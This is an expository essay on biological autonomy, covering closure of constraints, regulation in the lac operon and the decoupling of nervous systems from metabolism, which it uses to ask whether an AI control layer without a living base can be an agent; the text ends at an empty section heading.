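# Nervous systems, metabolism and AI: can a control layer without a living base be an agent?

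## Self-maintenance and the two sides of autonomy

Organizational theories of life, developed in theoretical biology and the philosophy of biology, hold that living things differ from other physical systems in the way their parts produce, repair and regulate one another. The best-known precursor of these theories is the theory of autopoiesis ("self-production"), which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed in the early 1970s. Alvaro Moreno and other philosophers at the University of the Basque Country have done much of the work since.

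On these theories, the nervous system is unusual because it is partly independent of metabolism, the network of chemical reactions by which a body makes and powers itself. Metabolism builds and supplies the nervous system but does not determine what the neurons do from moment to moment. This is called dynamical decoupling. If an animal's brain runs largely free of its metabolism, an AI system might be the same kind of thing without that living base. Both would be control layers, meaning subsystems that regulate other processes. But perhaps the living base is what makes a brain's activity the animal's own, and a control layer without one regulates on behalf of somebody else. Which view is right depends on what organisms gain, besides survival, from maintaining themselves.

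### Lasting and self-maintenance

A rock lasts because its atoms sit in a stable arrangement that needs no supply of energy. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, class rocks, crystals and planetary systems as conservative structures, which persist indefinitely once formed. A whirlpool, by contrast, disappears when the water stops flowing. It exists only far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which everything that could even out has done so and no net flow of matter or energy remains. Physicists call whirlpools, hurricanes and oscillating chemical reactions dissipative structures.

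A candle flame shows how such a structure can help to keep itself going. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax and drives a current of air upward, which draws in fresh oxygen to burn with the wax vapour. The flame can also recover from a small disturbance. As Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) note in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, the temperature climbs again after a light puff of air and the upward flow re-forms. Unlike a rock, the flame therefore contributes to the conditions of its own existence. Its processes are also precarious, meaning that they would run down without the activity of the flame as a whole.

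Organisms are precarious in the same way. Proteins are short-lived and lose their working shape when temperature or acidity changes, so a cell needs nutrients to keep replacing them. Bich (2024) adds in *Biological Organization* that living things cannot shut down their own processes the way a machine can be left idle. Even bacterial spores, which come closest, do so only in part. A computer is more like a rock. It needs current to run but not to go on existing as a computer, and Montévil and Mossio (2015) observe in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that its components do not disintegrate when somebody takes it apart, just as the pieces of a broken rock do not dissolve.

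A flame maintains itself, but Moreno and colleagues do not consider it autonomous because it merely reacts to disturbances and cannot act selectively. They also cite an argument from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee. A tree bent by the wind springs back, but physical law fixes each state of the tree from the one before, so no alternative was possible. For Pattee, a system compensates actively only if it contains structures that can steer its processes one way rather than another.

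### Closure of constraints

The technical word for a steering structure is "constraint", and Montévil and Mossio give it an exact definition. Take a process that turns A into B, and a time scale τ on which it happens. A thing C is a constraint on that process at τ if two conditions hold:

1. The process goes differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
2. Those features of C that make the difference remain unchanged by the process over τ.

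Blood vessels meet both conditions. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would spread through the body by diffusion, and their shape is the same afterwards as before. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, also meets them. It changes briefly when it binds to the reacting molecule, but returns to its original configuration by the end of the reaction. The time scale matters because vessels grow and enzymes decay over longer periods. A constraint also channels a flow of matter or energy from elsewhere without adding any of its own to the result.

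An inclined plane constrains the ball that rolls down it, but the rolling does not build or repair the plane. In a cell, the constrained processes do rebuild the things that constrain them. Montévil and Mossio first describe this as a relation between two constraints, in which C1 depends on C2 if C2 constrains a process that produces the features C1 needs to work. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, and on the messenger RNA that carries the protein's sequence. Both constrain the enzyme's production without being used up in it. Ribosomes in turn contain proteins that enzymes help to make, so the dependence is circular. Constraints that depend on one another in this way realize closure of constraints.

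The closure applies only to the constraints, since matter and energy constantly pass through an organism. *Constraints and Organisational Closure*, the first chapter of Moreno and Matteo Mossio's *Biological Autonomy* (2015), distinguishes an open regime of thermodynamic processes from a closed regime of dependence among the components that constrain them. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had earlier expressed a similar idea in terms of work. Work is the constrained release of energy, and building constraints takes work. An engineer supplies the constraints in a heat engine, while a living cell uses the work its constraints make possible to rebuild those constraints.

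Time scales are a weak point of the definition. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Review of Biological Autonomy*, take up an objection from the philosopher Cliff Hooker and point out that organisms make or repair some constraints on the same time scale as the processes those constraints govern. They do not consider the problem fatal, and suggest as one possible remedy Pattee's idea that constraints appear when one moves to a description of the system that leaves out some of the dynamical detail. But then what counts as a constraint depends partly on the description an investigator picks. Someone could describe the flame's hot zone and its rising air current as two structures that maintain each other, and the flame would begin to look closed as well. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, themselves call it controversial whether self-organizing dissipative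 systems determine themselves in some simpler way. So the border between flame and cell is less sharp than the definition suggests. This does not change how the definition classifies a computer, because computing does not rebuild the chips it runs on.

### Constitutive and interactive processes

Closure alone would not keep a cell alive for long, because the cell has to manage what crosses its boundary as well as build itself. Moreno and colleagues call the processes that build the system, mainly metabolism, constitutive, because they produce the system and largely determine what it is. Interactive processes control the system's exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help maintain it.

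Their example of an interactive process is the pumping of ions, which are electrically charged atoms or molecules, across the cell membrane. If ions build up inside a cell, water follows them in by osmosis, and the cell swells and may burst. Proteins in the membrane prevent this by pumping ions out, against the direction they would drift on their own. This takes energy, which a chain of reactions inside the cell delivers in a form the pumps can use. Metabolism makes and powers the pumps, which in turn maintain the conditions inside the cell that metabolism needs to continue.

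Neither kind of process could therefore have come first, with the other added later. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that this follows from the physics, because a system that exists only through a flow of matter and energy is "hungry" from the start, and its interactions with the environment are part of what makes it a system. Their theory differs here from autopoiesis, in which the environment is mainly a source of disturbances that the organism must compensate for. Moreno and Mossio also ascribe closure to the constraints on the organism's processes, whereas Maturana and Varela ascribed it to the processes themselves.

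In the simplest cells, the two kinds of process are even more closely integrated. Barandiaran and Moreno describe a minimal form of autonomy in which regulation is spread over the whole network of reactions, so the regulating parts cannot be distinguished from the regulated ones. The nearest living example they give is *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside certain insects. Its host supplies it with nutrients under almost constant conditions, and its mechanisms for adapting to change have largely degenerated. It still makes and reproduces itself and exchanges materials with its surroundings, so Barandiaran and Moreno count it as alive, but not as an adaptive or interactive agent.

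*Buchnera* is close to being a living base with hardly any control layer. If the comparison with the brain holds, an AI system would be the opposite, a control layer without a living base. A minimal cell could not be reduced to control alone, because the same reactions build and regulate it, and stopping one function would stop the other. Even imagining control without metabolism requires an organism whose regulation has moved into a separate subsystem.

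### How self-maintenance yields norms

People can set any standard they like for a machine. A thermostat that holds a room at 23 °C works well if its owner wants 23 °C, but a different owner might want 15 °C. Letting the room freeze may annoy the owner, but failing to meet the standard does not make the thermostat itself start to break down.

Barandiaran and Moreno argue that a cell has a different kind of standard. A system far from equilibrium exists only as long as certain processes continue in it. They call a process functional if it contributes to this self-maintenance. A functional process becomes normative if other processes depend on it to make their own contributions. Ion pumping is an example. The pumps hold chemical concentrations at levels that let metabolic reactions run at the right rate, those reactions sustain the rest of the network, and the network produces the membrane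 that contains the pumps. If the pumping fails, this cycle stops and the cell dies. The states a cell has to maintain are the ones in which it can exist. Pumping can therefore go well or badly for the cell itself, regardless of what an observer, designer or user wants from it, and the theory calls this kind of standard a norm.

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) reject the cybernetic view, dating from the 1940s, that a system is goal-directed whenever it corrects deviations from some state, as a thermostat does. Following the philosopher Mark Bedau among others, they argue that this criterion is too broad. It would count a marble in a bowl as goal-directed, because the marble settles back at the bottom after a push. It can even class an organism's dysfunctional behaviour as functional, so long as the behaviour tends steadily toward some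 state.

On the main rival theory, norms come from history, so the heart is supposed to pump blood because natural selection favoured pumping in earlier hearts. Mossio and colleagues grant that this gives functions a real standard, but they want the standard to lie in the creature's present organization. They tie functions to self-maintenance that is both closed and differentiated. Self-maintenance is differentiated when the task is divided among distinct parts with distinct effects. This requirement would presumably keep a candle flame from having functions even if someone found a way to describe the flame as closed.

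What a cell needs to survive may not amount to a norm. Cells burst unless they pump ions, and "the cell must pump" may mean only that. For anything to be good or bad *for the cell*, its continued existence has to matter to it, and closure of constraints does not show this by itself. A defender of the theory can make the smaller claim that nobody else sets the cell's standard. That seems right, and it is enough to distinguish the cell from the thermostat, but it leaves open whether the cell has interests.

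### Two kinds of autonomy, and one troublesome word

A system has constitutive autonomy when it produces and maintains its own organization, and interactive autonomy when it regulates its dealings with the environment by its own norms. In *Biological Autonomy*, Moreno and Mossio treat these as two dimensions of one property, and an organism needs both to count as autonomous. Winning and Bechtel quote a description of the interactive dimension, in which the system promotes "the conditions of its own existence through its interaction with the environment".

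Taken strictly, that wording would settle the question about AI, because a system that does not maintain its own existence has no such conditions to promote and so could not be interactively autonomous. The broader definition requires only that a system have its own norms, which allows for norms that come from something other than metabolism. The theory's proponents have reason to allow this, since Moreno and colleagues concede that the motives of behaviour in complex agents do not reduce to survival. They also mention proposals that sensing and moving might generate a self-sustaining organization of their own.

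A different pair of terms comes from artificial life, which studies living systems by building models of them. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, surveyed how researchers in the field used the word and sorted the uses into behavioural and constitutive autonomy. Behavioural autonomy requires a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with the environment. The behaviour can serve anyone's standards, and a designer may decide from outside what the system is and what it is for. The loosest usage they found covers even a remotely controlled Mars explorer. Interactive autonomy requires much more, so the two terms are not synonyms. A robot that reliably does what its builders want is behaviourally autonomous, but it is disputed whether such a robot has any norms of its own.

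Their constitutive autonomy is also wider than Moreno and Mossio's constitutive dimension, because it covers any system that constitutes its own identity. Varela had widened the idea in this way in 1979, when he separated autonomy from the production of physical components. Researchers also disagree about whether autonomy comes in degrees. For Varela a system either is autopoietic or is not, whereas the philosopher Mark Bickhard speaks of kinds and degrees of contribution to one's own persistence. Froese and colleagues concluded that artificial agents had gained behavioural autonomy since the early 1990s, but that most of the research behind those gains did not address how an agent's identity could arise from its own operation.

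Even authors who broadly agree use the word "constitutive" differently. Moreno and colleagues contrast constitutive processes with interactive ones, and the word has that sense from here on. In the same year, Barandiaran and Moreno called the processes that produce the system "constructive" and used "constitutive" for both these and the interactive ones. Froese and colleagues use the word in the widest sense, which makes the most difference to the AI question because a robot whose habits sustained one another might be constitutively autonomous in their sense without making or repairing any of its parts.

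## What dynamical decoupling means

Unlike a minimal cell, which has no separate parts for control, nearly all living bacteria contain molecules that build nothing and only adjust what other molecules do. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues reserve the word "regulation" for this arrangement. By their definition, a cell regulates itself when a dedicated subsystem, dynamically decoupled from the cell's constitutive regime, adjusts that regime in response to a disturbance and so helps the cell survive it.

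A cell's constitutive regime is its network of constitutive processes and their constraints, such as enzymes and membranes. When this regime builds, feeds and repairs a control layer, it is that layer's constitutive base. The constraints exert first-order control because they act directly on flows of matter and energy. A regulator exerts second-order control by acting on those constraints, for example by switching an enzyme's production on or off.

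### Compensation without a regulator

Cells can absorb a good deal of disturbance without a separate control layer. The chemical engineer Tibor Gánti designed a hypothetical minimal cell, the chemoton, out of three chemical cycles. One turns nutrients into building materials, one copies a long template molecule and one grows the membrane. Each uses what another produces, in fixed proportions, so their rates are linked. A change in the nutrient supply alters the rates of all three until they match again. The whole network compensates for the change, rather than any single part of it. Bich and colleagues call this dynamic stability.

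They apply the same label to a proposal by David Deamer, who studies the origin of life. He suggested that large molecules inside the first cells might have disturbed the membrane and let in more nutrients, which would speed up growth. The disturbed membrane might also have taken up new membrane molecules faster and so tightened again. Deamer called this a primitive regulatory mechanism, but the response consists only of changes in the amounts of substances and how fast they form, and every part involved is also part of the growing cell.

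Negative feedback is a harder case, since many biologists treat it as the essence of regulation. Suppose an enzyme catalyzes the first in a chain of reactions, and the final product can bind to that enzyme and disable it. The chain slows down when the product builds up and speeds up again when the cell uses it. Bich and colleagues consider this a borderline case but don't count it as regulation. The enzyme is itself part of the chain, and its state follows from the amount of product, so there is no controlling subsystem distinct from a controlled one.

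Homeostasis means that some quantity stays within a certain range, whatever keeps it there. Dynamic stability and feedback often produce it. Regulation usually begins by changing something, as when a bacterium switches from one food to another, although the change may keep other quantities steady.

A cell that relied on dynamic stability alone would have more difficulty responding to disturbances as it grew more complex. The response has to spread through many local interactions, which takes longer in a larger network, and the network may settle into the wrong one of several possible states. A dedicated switch avoids much of this difficulty because it can move the network from one working state to another without waiting for every part to adjust to its neighbours.

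### The five requirements

Bich and colleagues set five conditions for a subsystem to count as regulatory:

1. The constitutive regime produces the subsystem.
2. The subsystem is dynamically decoupled from that regime. It works on a different dynamical scale, and the quantities of material passing through metabolism do not dictate what it does.
3. Specific changes inside or outside the cell set it off, rather than a change in the concentration of its own components.
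4. Its function is to shift the cell from one constitutive regime to another, reversibly or irreversibly.
5. The new regime can cope with the conditions that set off the shift, so the cell can survive a wider range of circumstances.

For Bich and colleagues, a cell can meet the demand that it produce its own regulators without making every component. Early in evolution, some components may have come ready-made from the surroundings, but the cell itself must have assembled them into a working mechanism.

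Their term for the freedom in the decoupling condition is "stoichiometrically free". Stoichiometry deals with the quantities of substances in chemical reactions, such as how many molecules of one substance a reaction uses for each molecule of another. They borrow an example from James Griesemer and Eörs Szathmáry about chain molecules in a chemoton. Suppose a chain is made of two kinds of unit, A and B. The supply from metabolism determines how many of each end up in the chain, but not their order. Ten As and ten Bs can be arranged in 184,756 orders, all of which use exactly the same material. If the order affects what the chain does, the supply of material does not fully determine the chain's effects.

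A decoupled regulator is still not self-sufficient. Bich and colleagues write that decoupling the regulator from the regime "by no means implies that they are independent", since the regime still builds and maintains the regulator. Barandiaran and Moreno add that free variation in the regulator is useful only if some further link connects it back to the base. Without such a link, the regulator could take any state and the cell would be no better off.

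Bich and colleagues describe regulation as something early cells acquired on top of a network that already maintained itself. In a later paper on purpose in biology, Bich argues that closure in organisms requires regulation. A cell lacks the room and energy to make all its proteins at once, and it cannot divide all the time, so something has to start and stop these activities. If he is right, the base needs the control layer to keep working, just as the control layer needs the base to exist. *Buchnera* is an awkward case for this view because it survives with very little adaptive machinery, though it has not lost all of it.

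### The lac operon

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* prefers glucose but can also live on lactose, the sugar in milk. To use lactose, it makes three proteins, whose genes lie side by side on its DNA in a unit called the lac operon. One of them, lactose permease, carries lactose into the cell, and another, β-galactosidase, breaks the lactose down. In 1961, François Jacob and Monod explained how the cell avoids making these proteins when they would be useless. Bich and colleagues use the operon to test their five conditions.

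Two short stretches of DNA control the genes. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that transcribes genes, attaches to the promoter. A protein called the lac repressor attaches to the operator and blocks transcription. The switch then works as follows:

1. Without lactose, the repressor sits on the operator and the cell makes hardly any of the three proteins.
2. When lactose arrives, a little of it gets in, and the few β-galactosidase molecules already present turn some of it into a closely related sugar, allolactose.
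3. Allolactose binds to the repressor, which changes shape and lets go of the DNA.
4. The polymerase still needs help from another protein, CAP, to start transcription. CAP binds to the promoter only when it carries a small molecule, cyclic AMP, which builds up when glucose is absent.
5. With the repressor gone and CAP in place, the cell makes the three proteins and changes over to lactose. If the lactose runs out, the repressor returns to the operator.

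The cell therefore switches to lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is not. The regulatory subsystem consists of the control regions of the DNA, the repressor and CAP. All of these depend on metabolism, because the cell has to copy the DNA and assemble the proteins. The subsystem changes which enzymes the cell contains, and so which food the cell lives on.

It is harder to say exactly what the subsystem is free from. Bich and colleagues claim that the repressor's activity does not depend on its concentration, which they describe as low and stable, at about four repressors per cell. But measurements in *The effect of LacI autoregulation on the performance of the lactose utilization system in Escherichia coli* put the average at no more than about 15 per cell without an inducer, a molecule that releases the repressor, and about 40 with one. The number rises because the repressor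 normally limits its own production, and the inducer lifts that limit. The number of repressors also affects how much they reduce transcription. According to the calculations in *Self-consistent theory of transcriptional control in complex regulatory architectures*, two or three are enough to cut it about a hundredfold. *Tuning Transcriptional Regulation through Signaling* builds on experiments in which the number of repressors affected gene expression even without an inducer.

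A formula from *Predictive shifts in free energy couple mutations to their phenotypic consequences* helps to show how much of the claim survives. In simplified notation, and for a gene with a single repressor site, it reads:

expression = 1 / (1 + k · R · p(c))

Expression here is relative to the same gene without any repressor. R is the number of repressors in the cell, k is how strongly they bind to the operator, and p(c) is the share of repressors in the DNA-binding state at inducer concentration c. For example, with k = 1 and R = 10, expression is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, if all repressors can bind (p = 1). If the inducer lowers p to 0.01, expression rises to about 91 per cent. Doubling R to 20 changes these figures to about 5 and 83 per cent. Metabolism thus affects how strong the repression is, but R does not appear in p(c), and the inducer turns the repression on and off. So Bich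 and colleagues are right that a change in the repressor's concentration does not trigger the switch, but their broader statement that the repressor's activity does not depend on its concentration is too strong.

How a repressor responds to a signal depends on its structure. *Deciphering regulatory architectures from synthetic single-cell expression patterns* explains that the amino acid tryptophan activates the repressor of the genes *E. coli* uses to make it, whereas allolactose disables the lac repressor. Nobody could predict which of these effects a small molecule would have just from how much of it a cell contains.

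Biologists often exploit this with IPTG, a synthetic substitute for allolactose. It releases the repressor, but cells cannot break it down, as *A common inducer molecule enhances sugar utilization by Shewanella oneidensis MR-1* notes. A researcher can therefore switch on the lactose genes in a cell that has no lactose to digest. *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* predicts that this useless expression slows growth by about 0.2 doublings per hour. Bacteria that grew for many generations with IPTG and no suitable sugar evolved lower expression. *Nonlinear Fitness Landscape of a Molecular Pathway* attributes the burden to making the proteins and transporting IPTG into the cell. Every molecule works as usual and the cell still does worse, so the control layer has gone wrong by the cell's own standard.

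However, the operon is a less clear example than Bich and colleagues suggest. Its natural inducer, allolactose, is produced by β-galactosidase, one of the proteins the operon controls (*Development of the Mammalian Expression Vector System that can be Induced by IPTG and/or Lactose*). Cyclic AMP also reflects the cell's sugar supply. This looks rather like the enzyme that is disabled by its own end product. Bich and colleagues reply in effect that the concentration of a metabolite must not be the *direct* input, but this reply depends heavily on what counts as direct. A better way to separate the two cases is by what else the controlling part does. The disabled enzyme works on the chain that it slows down, while the lac repressor processes no sugar. This difference in the division of labour is real, but it makes decoupling a matter of degree.

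The same analysis fits bacterial chemotaxis. Receptors steer a swimming cell towards food by chemically modifying a messenger protein, without changing the amount of that protein. Barandiaran and Moreno count the lac operon as adaptive but not as an example of agency, because the changes it makes are mainly internal to the cell.

### A small model

Three equations make the definition easier to work with. They are an illustration made for this text and do not come from the literature:

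dx/dt = F(x, e, a(n))

dn/dt = G(n, s(e); θ)

dθ/dt = P(x) − δθ

Here x is the state of the base, such as the levels of sugars and enzymes in a cell. The control state n is what the control layer is currently doing, for example the share of repressors that can bind to DNA. The control structure θ is the equipment that does it, such as the stock of working repressors. The environment is e, sensing is s and action is a. F and G are the rules by which x and n change, P is the rate at which the base builds the control structure, and δ is the rate at which that structure decays.

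The base maintains the structure, because P depends on x. If P is 1 unit per hour and δ is 0.1 per hour, θ settles at 10 units, where building and decay balance. If the base then fails and P drops to 0, θ shrinks as θ(t) = θ(0) · e^(−0.1t), where t is the time in hours and e ≈ 2.718. Half of it is gone after about 6.9 hours (ln 2 / 0.1), and only 9 per cent remains after a day. n can keep responding to the environment until the structure has decayed too far, so control may outlast its base for a while.

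The base does not fix the control state, because x does not appear in G. Two cells with the same x and θ can have different values of n if they have met different environments. The base influences n only slowly, by changing θ. This is too simple for the lac operon, where allolactose and cyclic AMP arise inside the cell, so sensing would have to be s(e, x). The weaker claim is then that x affects n but does not determine it alone. A control process that consumes energy, as a neuron's does, would also depend on x to run at all.

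Finally, control acts back on the base, because a(n) appears in F. The equations don't require this effect to be helpful. They describe IPTG slowing growth by changing n just as well as they describe a useful switch to lactose. Bich and colleagues need their fifth requirement to rule out a subsystem that usually harms the cell.

### Four things that decoupling is not

Physical separation is neither necessary nor sufficient for dynamical decoupling. The lac repressor floats in the same fluid as the metabolic enzymes, and the operator lies right beside the genes it controls. By contrast, two pistons at opposite ends of a hydraulic line may be metres apart, but pushing one moves the other by a fixed amount.

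Modularity describes how parts are grouped. A module has many connections within itself and few to the outside. The chemoton has three easily distinguishable cycles, but none can change its rate without affecting the others. In bacteria, by contrast, the parts are so tightly integrated that Bich and colleagues find it difficult to pick out even simple functional modules, which is why they look for decoupling in how the parts operate and not in the cell's anatomy.

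A difference in timescale is easier to confuse with decoupling, because Bich and colleagues explain decoupling partly by saying that the regulator and the regime work at distinct intrinsic rates. But a slow process can completely determine a fast one. Suppose the rule for the control state were dn/dt = k(h(x) − n), where h(x) is some value that the base fixes and k is 100 per hour. Then n would close almost two-thirds of any gap between itself and h(x) within 36 seconds, even if the base took hours to change. Despite this large difference in rates, n would only follow x. A structure that lasts much longer than the activity it supports does make decoupling easier, since θ can stay nearly constant while n varies, but n's freedom comes from the variables that G leaves out.

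Decoupling does not imply that the control layer is independent of material, either in the sense that it needs no supply of matter or in the sense that it could do the same work if it were made of something else. The repressor does need a supply of matter, as the decay of θ illustrates. Perhaps some other material could do its job, but the decoupling does not show this. The repressor's particular shape is why it responds to allolactose, and IPTG can replace allolactose only because it fits the same protein.

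### What detachment removes

The requirements for regulation concern both a regulator and a regime that builds it and benefits from it, so decoupling, as defined here, is a relation within one system. A detached control layer has no constitutive base of its own that produces or maintains it. Without that base, the relation does not exist, so the layer is not an extreme case of decoupling.

The lac repressor has itself been moved part of the way towards being a control layer without a living base. *Development of the Mammalian Expression Vector System* describes a line of human kidney cells given the repressor's gene and a gene for a green fluorescent protein that the repressor would control. The cells made almost none of the fluorescent protein without an inducer, and a little with the inducer IPTG. The human cells build the repressor and the inducer switches it, so the base still maintains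 the structure without fixing its state. But the fluorescence does nothing to keep the cells alive, so by the fifth requirement this is no longer regulation, and the switch works well or badly only by the experimenters' standard.

Full detachment also removes the upkeep. In the model, the first equation and the term P(x) disappear, and only the rule for n remains, with a structure θ that has to come from somewhere else. If nobody replaces the lost upkeep, θ decays, quickly in a cell and very slowly in a durable material where δ is close to zero. If somebody does, the third equation becomes dθ/dt = P(y) − δθ, where y is the state of another system, such as a repair workshop. As long as θ and the environment are the same as before, n behaves exactly as it did, so we cannot tell from its activity alone whether the layer has a base of its own. The layer may still sense, switch and act on things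 around it, but it no longer has a base that both builds it and depends on what it does.

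## How a nervous system is decoupled from metabolism

The lac operon works inside a cell about two micrometres long and can take minutes to respond. An animal fleeing a predator has to link its senses to its muscles within a fraction of a second, over distances thousands of times greater. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that chemical control cannot do this. In their account, neurons can because they control behaviour far more independently of metabolism than any molecular switch does, while metabolism still builds and feeds them. They call this hierarchical decoupling.

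### Where chemical control runs out

A cell's regulatory molecules share a small volume of fluid with its metabolic molecules. The few proteins that steer a swimming bacterium interfere little with metabolism. But each additional signal requires another substance, which might react with something the cell needs or use up material for growth. Barandiaran and Moreno conclude that chemical control can become only so complex before it seriously disrupts metabolism.

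Distance is a separate difficulty. Molecules diffuse by colliding at random, so one that has moved forward is as likely to go back as to continue. The typical time t that a molecule takes to get a distance L from its starting point, along a line, is

t ≈ L² / 2D

where D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how readily the substance spreads. A reasonable value for a small signalling molecule in water is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s. Jékely (2021), in *The chemical brain hypothesis for the origin of nervous systems*, gives figures equivalent to 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the hormone oxytocin and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the catecholamines, the group that includes adrenaline and dopamine. The table compares diffusion with an axon, the long fibre of a neuron, that conducts at 1 metre per second. Many axons are much faster.

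| Distance | Diffusion | Axon at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 1 millisecond | 0.001 milliseconds |
| 1 millimetre | 17 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 1 centimetre | 28 hours | 10 milliseconds |

Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so going ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. Over a centimetre, the axon carries a signal ten million times faster than diffusion does. Molecules that spread in three dimensions arrive about three times sooner than the formula suggests, and crowded tissue slows them down, but both effects are small compared with this difference. Neurons still use diffusion at most synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next, but the molecules cross only about 20 nanometres there, which takes less than a microsecond by the same formula.

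A large animal also has to move as one body. Even *Paramecium*, a single cell that swims by beating the many tiny hairs on its surface, is too big to coordinate them by diffusion alone. Barandiaran and Moreno point out that it relies instead on an electrical change that spreads through calcium channels. The change spreads quickly but evenly in all directions, so it can support only a narrow range of movements.

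Moreno and Lasa (2003), in *From Basic Adaptivity to Early Mind*, show that movement differs little from growth in the smallest organisms. The bacterium *Caulobacter* stays in one place while its surroundings are very wet. In dry periods it reproduces, and the new cells grow a flagellum, a whip-like tail that takes them somewhere wetter. Growing the tail and moving are two steps of one metabolic response. Cells with a nucleus are about 10,000 times bigger and need far more elaborate machinery to swim, and this machinery makes moving conflict with regenerating the cell.

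Each of these difficulties, taken alone, has another solution. Blood carries hormones around a human body in about a minute, so distance alone doesn't rule out chemical control. A sheet of electrically conducting cells can make a whole surface contract quickly without any neurons. But the bloodstream delivers the same mixture everywhere, and a conducting sheet passes every signal to all of its cells. Neither provides a fast connection, modifiable by experience, between two particular places. Barandiaran and Moreno's conclusion depends more on the need for such connections than on diffusion times.

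Plants lack such connections. Their cells exchange chemical signals mainly through channels between neighbours, which is slow. The Venus flytrap closes fast, but Moreno and Lasa regard it as a marginal case because metabolism controls the changes in water pressure that move its leaves, so more flexible movements have little room to evolve. A biologist explaining how a plant deals with its surroundings has to include growth, light and water supply, but can explain an animal's movements separately, in terms of senses, neurons and muscles.

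Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. They branch, they connect distant points selectively, and the strength of their connections can change. Barandiaran and Moreno also say that neurons use little metabolic energy. Brains use a good deal of energy, so this can only be true relative to other ways of doing the same job.

### The two senses of hierarchical decoupling

"Hierarchical" here refers to which level builds the other, not to a chain of command. Metabolism produces the neurons, the synapses and the fatty insulation around many axons, and supplies the energy that keeps them active. "Decoupling" has two senses, one that applies to the single neuron and one that applies to the whole organism.

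Within a neuron, electrical activity and metabolism interfere with each other very little. A neuron keeps different concentrations of ions on the two sides of its membrane. When channels in the membrane open, ions rush across and the voltage briefly jumps, producing a spike, or action potential. The ions that carry it, mostly sodium and potassium, are not building materials, so the neuron can fire without rearranging the chemistry that maintains it. The separation is incomplete because pumps must then use energy to restore the ion concentrations. Barandiaran and Moreno seem to mean that firing should not upset the cell's chemistry, nor should small changes in the chemistry upset the firing.

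In the other sense, the nervous system is decoupled from digestion, circulation and the rest of the body's upkeep because the same bodily state is compatible with many states of the nervous system. Two equally well-fed dogs with the same blood sugar will have different patterns of brain activity if one hears a key in the door and the other smells a rabbit. In the three-equation model, metabolism builds the control structure θ but doesn't fix the control state n.

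A nervous system can be decoupled from metabolism in one sense but not the other. Suppose every neuron's chemistry were kept separate from its spikes, but the network only relayed how full the stomach was. The neurons would be decoupled in the local sense, but the organism's metabolism would still determine what the nervous system did. Barandiaran and Moreno therefore also need to show that neural activity has sources of its own.

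They find these in the way neurons interact. A spike either happens or doesn't, so patterns of spikes stay stable and remain distinct when combined. Neurons form loops that return activity to where it started. Spikes can also release neuromodulators, substances that change how neurons respond to later spikes, so the network's activity alters its own rules. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses. If each neuron could only be on or off, there would be 2³⁰², or roughly 8 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. The worm's wiring excludes most of them, and real neurons have more than two states, but the number gives an idea of how little a signal with a few levels, such as hunger, could specify by itself.

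The order in neural activity comes partly from inherited wiring, which largely settles what simple nervous systems do, and partly from signals about the state of the body. Barandiaran and Moreno think that in most nervous systems these two sources leave a great deal open, and that the activity also organizes itself. Their standard example is the central pattern generator, a small circuit whose neurons produce a steady rhythm by acting on one another. Loops that run out through the muscles and back through the senses have a similar effect.

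### A test by prediction

Barandiaran and Moreno also give the claim an operational meaning. If the nervous system is hierarchically decoupled, the electrical and chemical states of other neurons, together with what the animal is sensing and doing, should predict a neuron's state much better than measurements of metabolism inside the cell and in organs such as the gut and the heart.

The paper proposes what decoupling would look like but reports no experiment that carries it out. A good result on the test would also not show that neural activity can do without metabolism. A healthy body holds many metabolic quantities nearly constant, and a constant can't predict changes in something else. You can't tell from the voltage at a wall socket which lamps in a house are on, but they all go out if the power fails. Metabolic variables could likewise predict a neuron's activity badly even though the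 neuron depends on them completely.

Other neurons may also predict a given neuron's activity well because they already reflect the state of the body. Suppose low blood sugar activates a group of hunger-sensitive neurons, which then activate this neuron. They will probably predict its activity better than blood sugar does because they are closer to it in the chain, even though low blood sugar started the chain. A stricter test would measure how much of the neuron's activity blood sugar doesn't explain, and check whether events outside the body account for the rest.

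The answer also depends on how far ahead the prediction reaches. Over the next ten milliseconds, a cell's activity is likely to depend most on the neurons that connect to it. Over a day, the time since an animal last ate may predict the average activity of its feeding circuits well. Hierarchical decoupling is therefore most plausible as a claim about moment-to-moment activity, which is how Barandiaran and Moreno generally use it.

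### Spike patterns and formal causation

When a motor neuron makes a muscle contract, the energy for the contraction comes from the muscle. Spikes reaching the end of the axon cause the neuron to release a transmitter, which starts a series of chemical reactions in the muscle cell that convert the cell's stored energy into mechanical work. Ten spikes spread over several seconds produce ten small twitches, while the same ten in a quick burst produce a single stronger contraction, even though the neuron uses about the same energy in both cases.

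Barandiaran and Moreno call this formal causation, because the effect depends on the form of the signal more than on its energy. They compare it to a key in a lock and to two computers joined by a cable. The sequence of amplitudes and frequencies in the cable's electrical signal, rather than the energy it delivers, changes what the receiving computer does. Moreno and Lasa had earlier made the same distinction, between configurational and energetic causes, following the theorist Peter Cariani.

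This is why they describe the nervous system as informational. They use the word in the sense of information theory, which measures how variation at one point carries over to another. They do not claim that spikes represent or mean anything, and a spike pattern could carry a lot of information in this sense without doing either.

Formal causation is too common to set nervous systems apart. A finger on a light switch selects an effect whose energy comes from the power station, and allolactose selects which genes a bacterium transcribes without supplying the energy for transcription. Neurons differ, as Moreno and Lasa explain, because their patterns of activity can act on one another many times before any of them reaches a muscle. Signals in a computer also act on one another before they produce any output, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on the nervous system being alive. Anything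 special about a living control layer must come from its relation to the body.

### Body signals and global coupling

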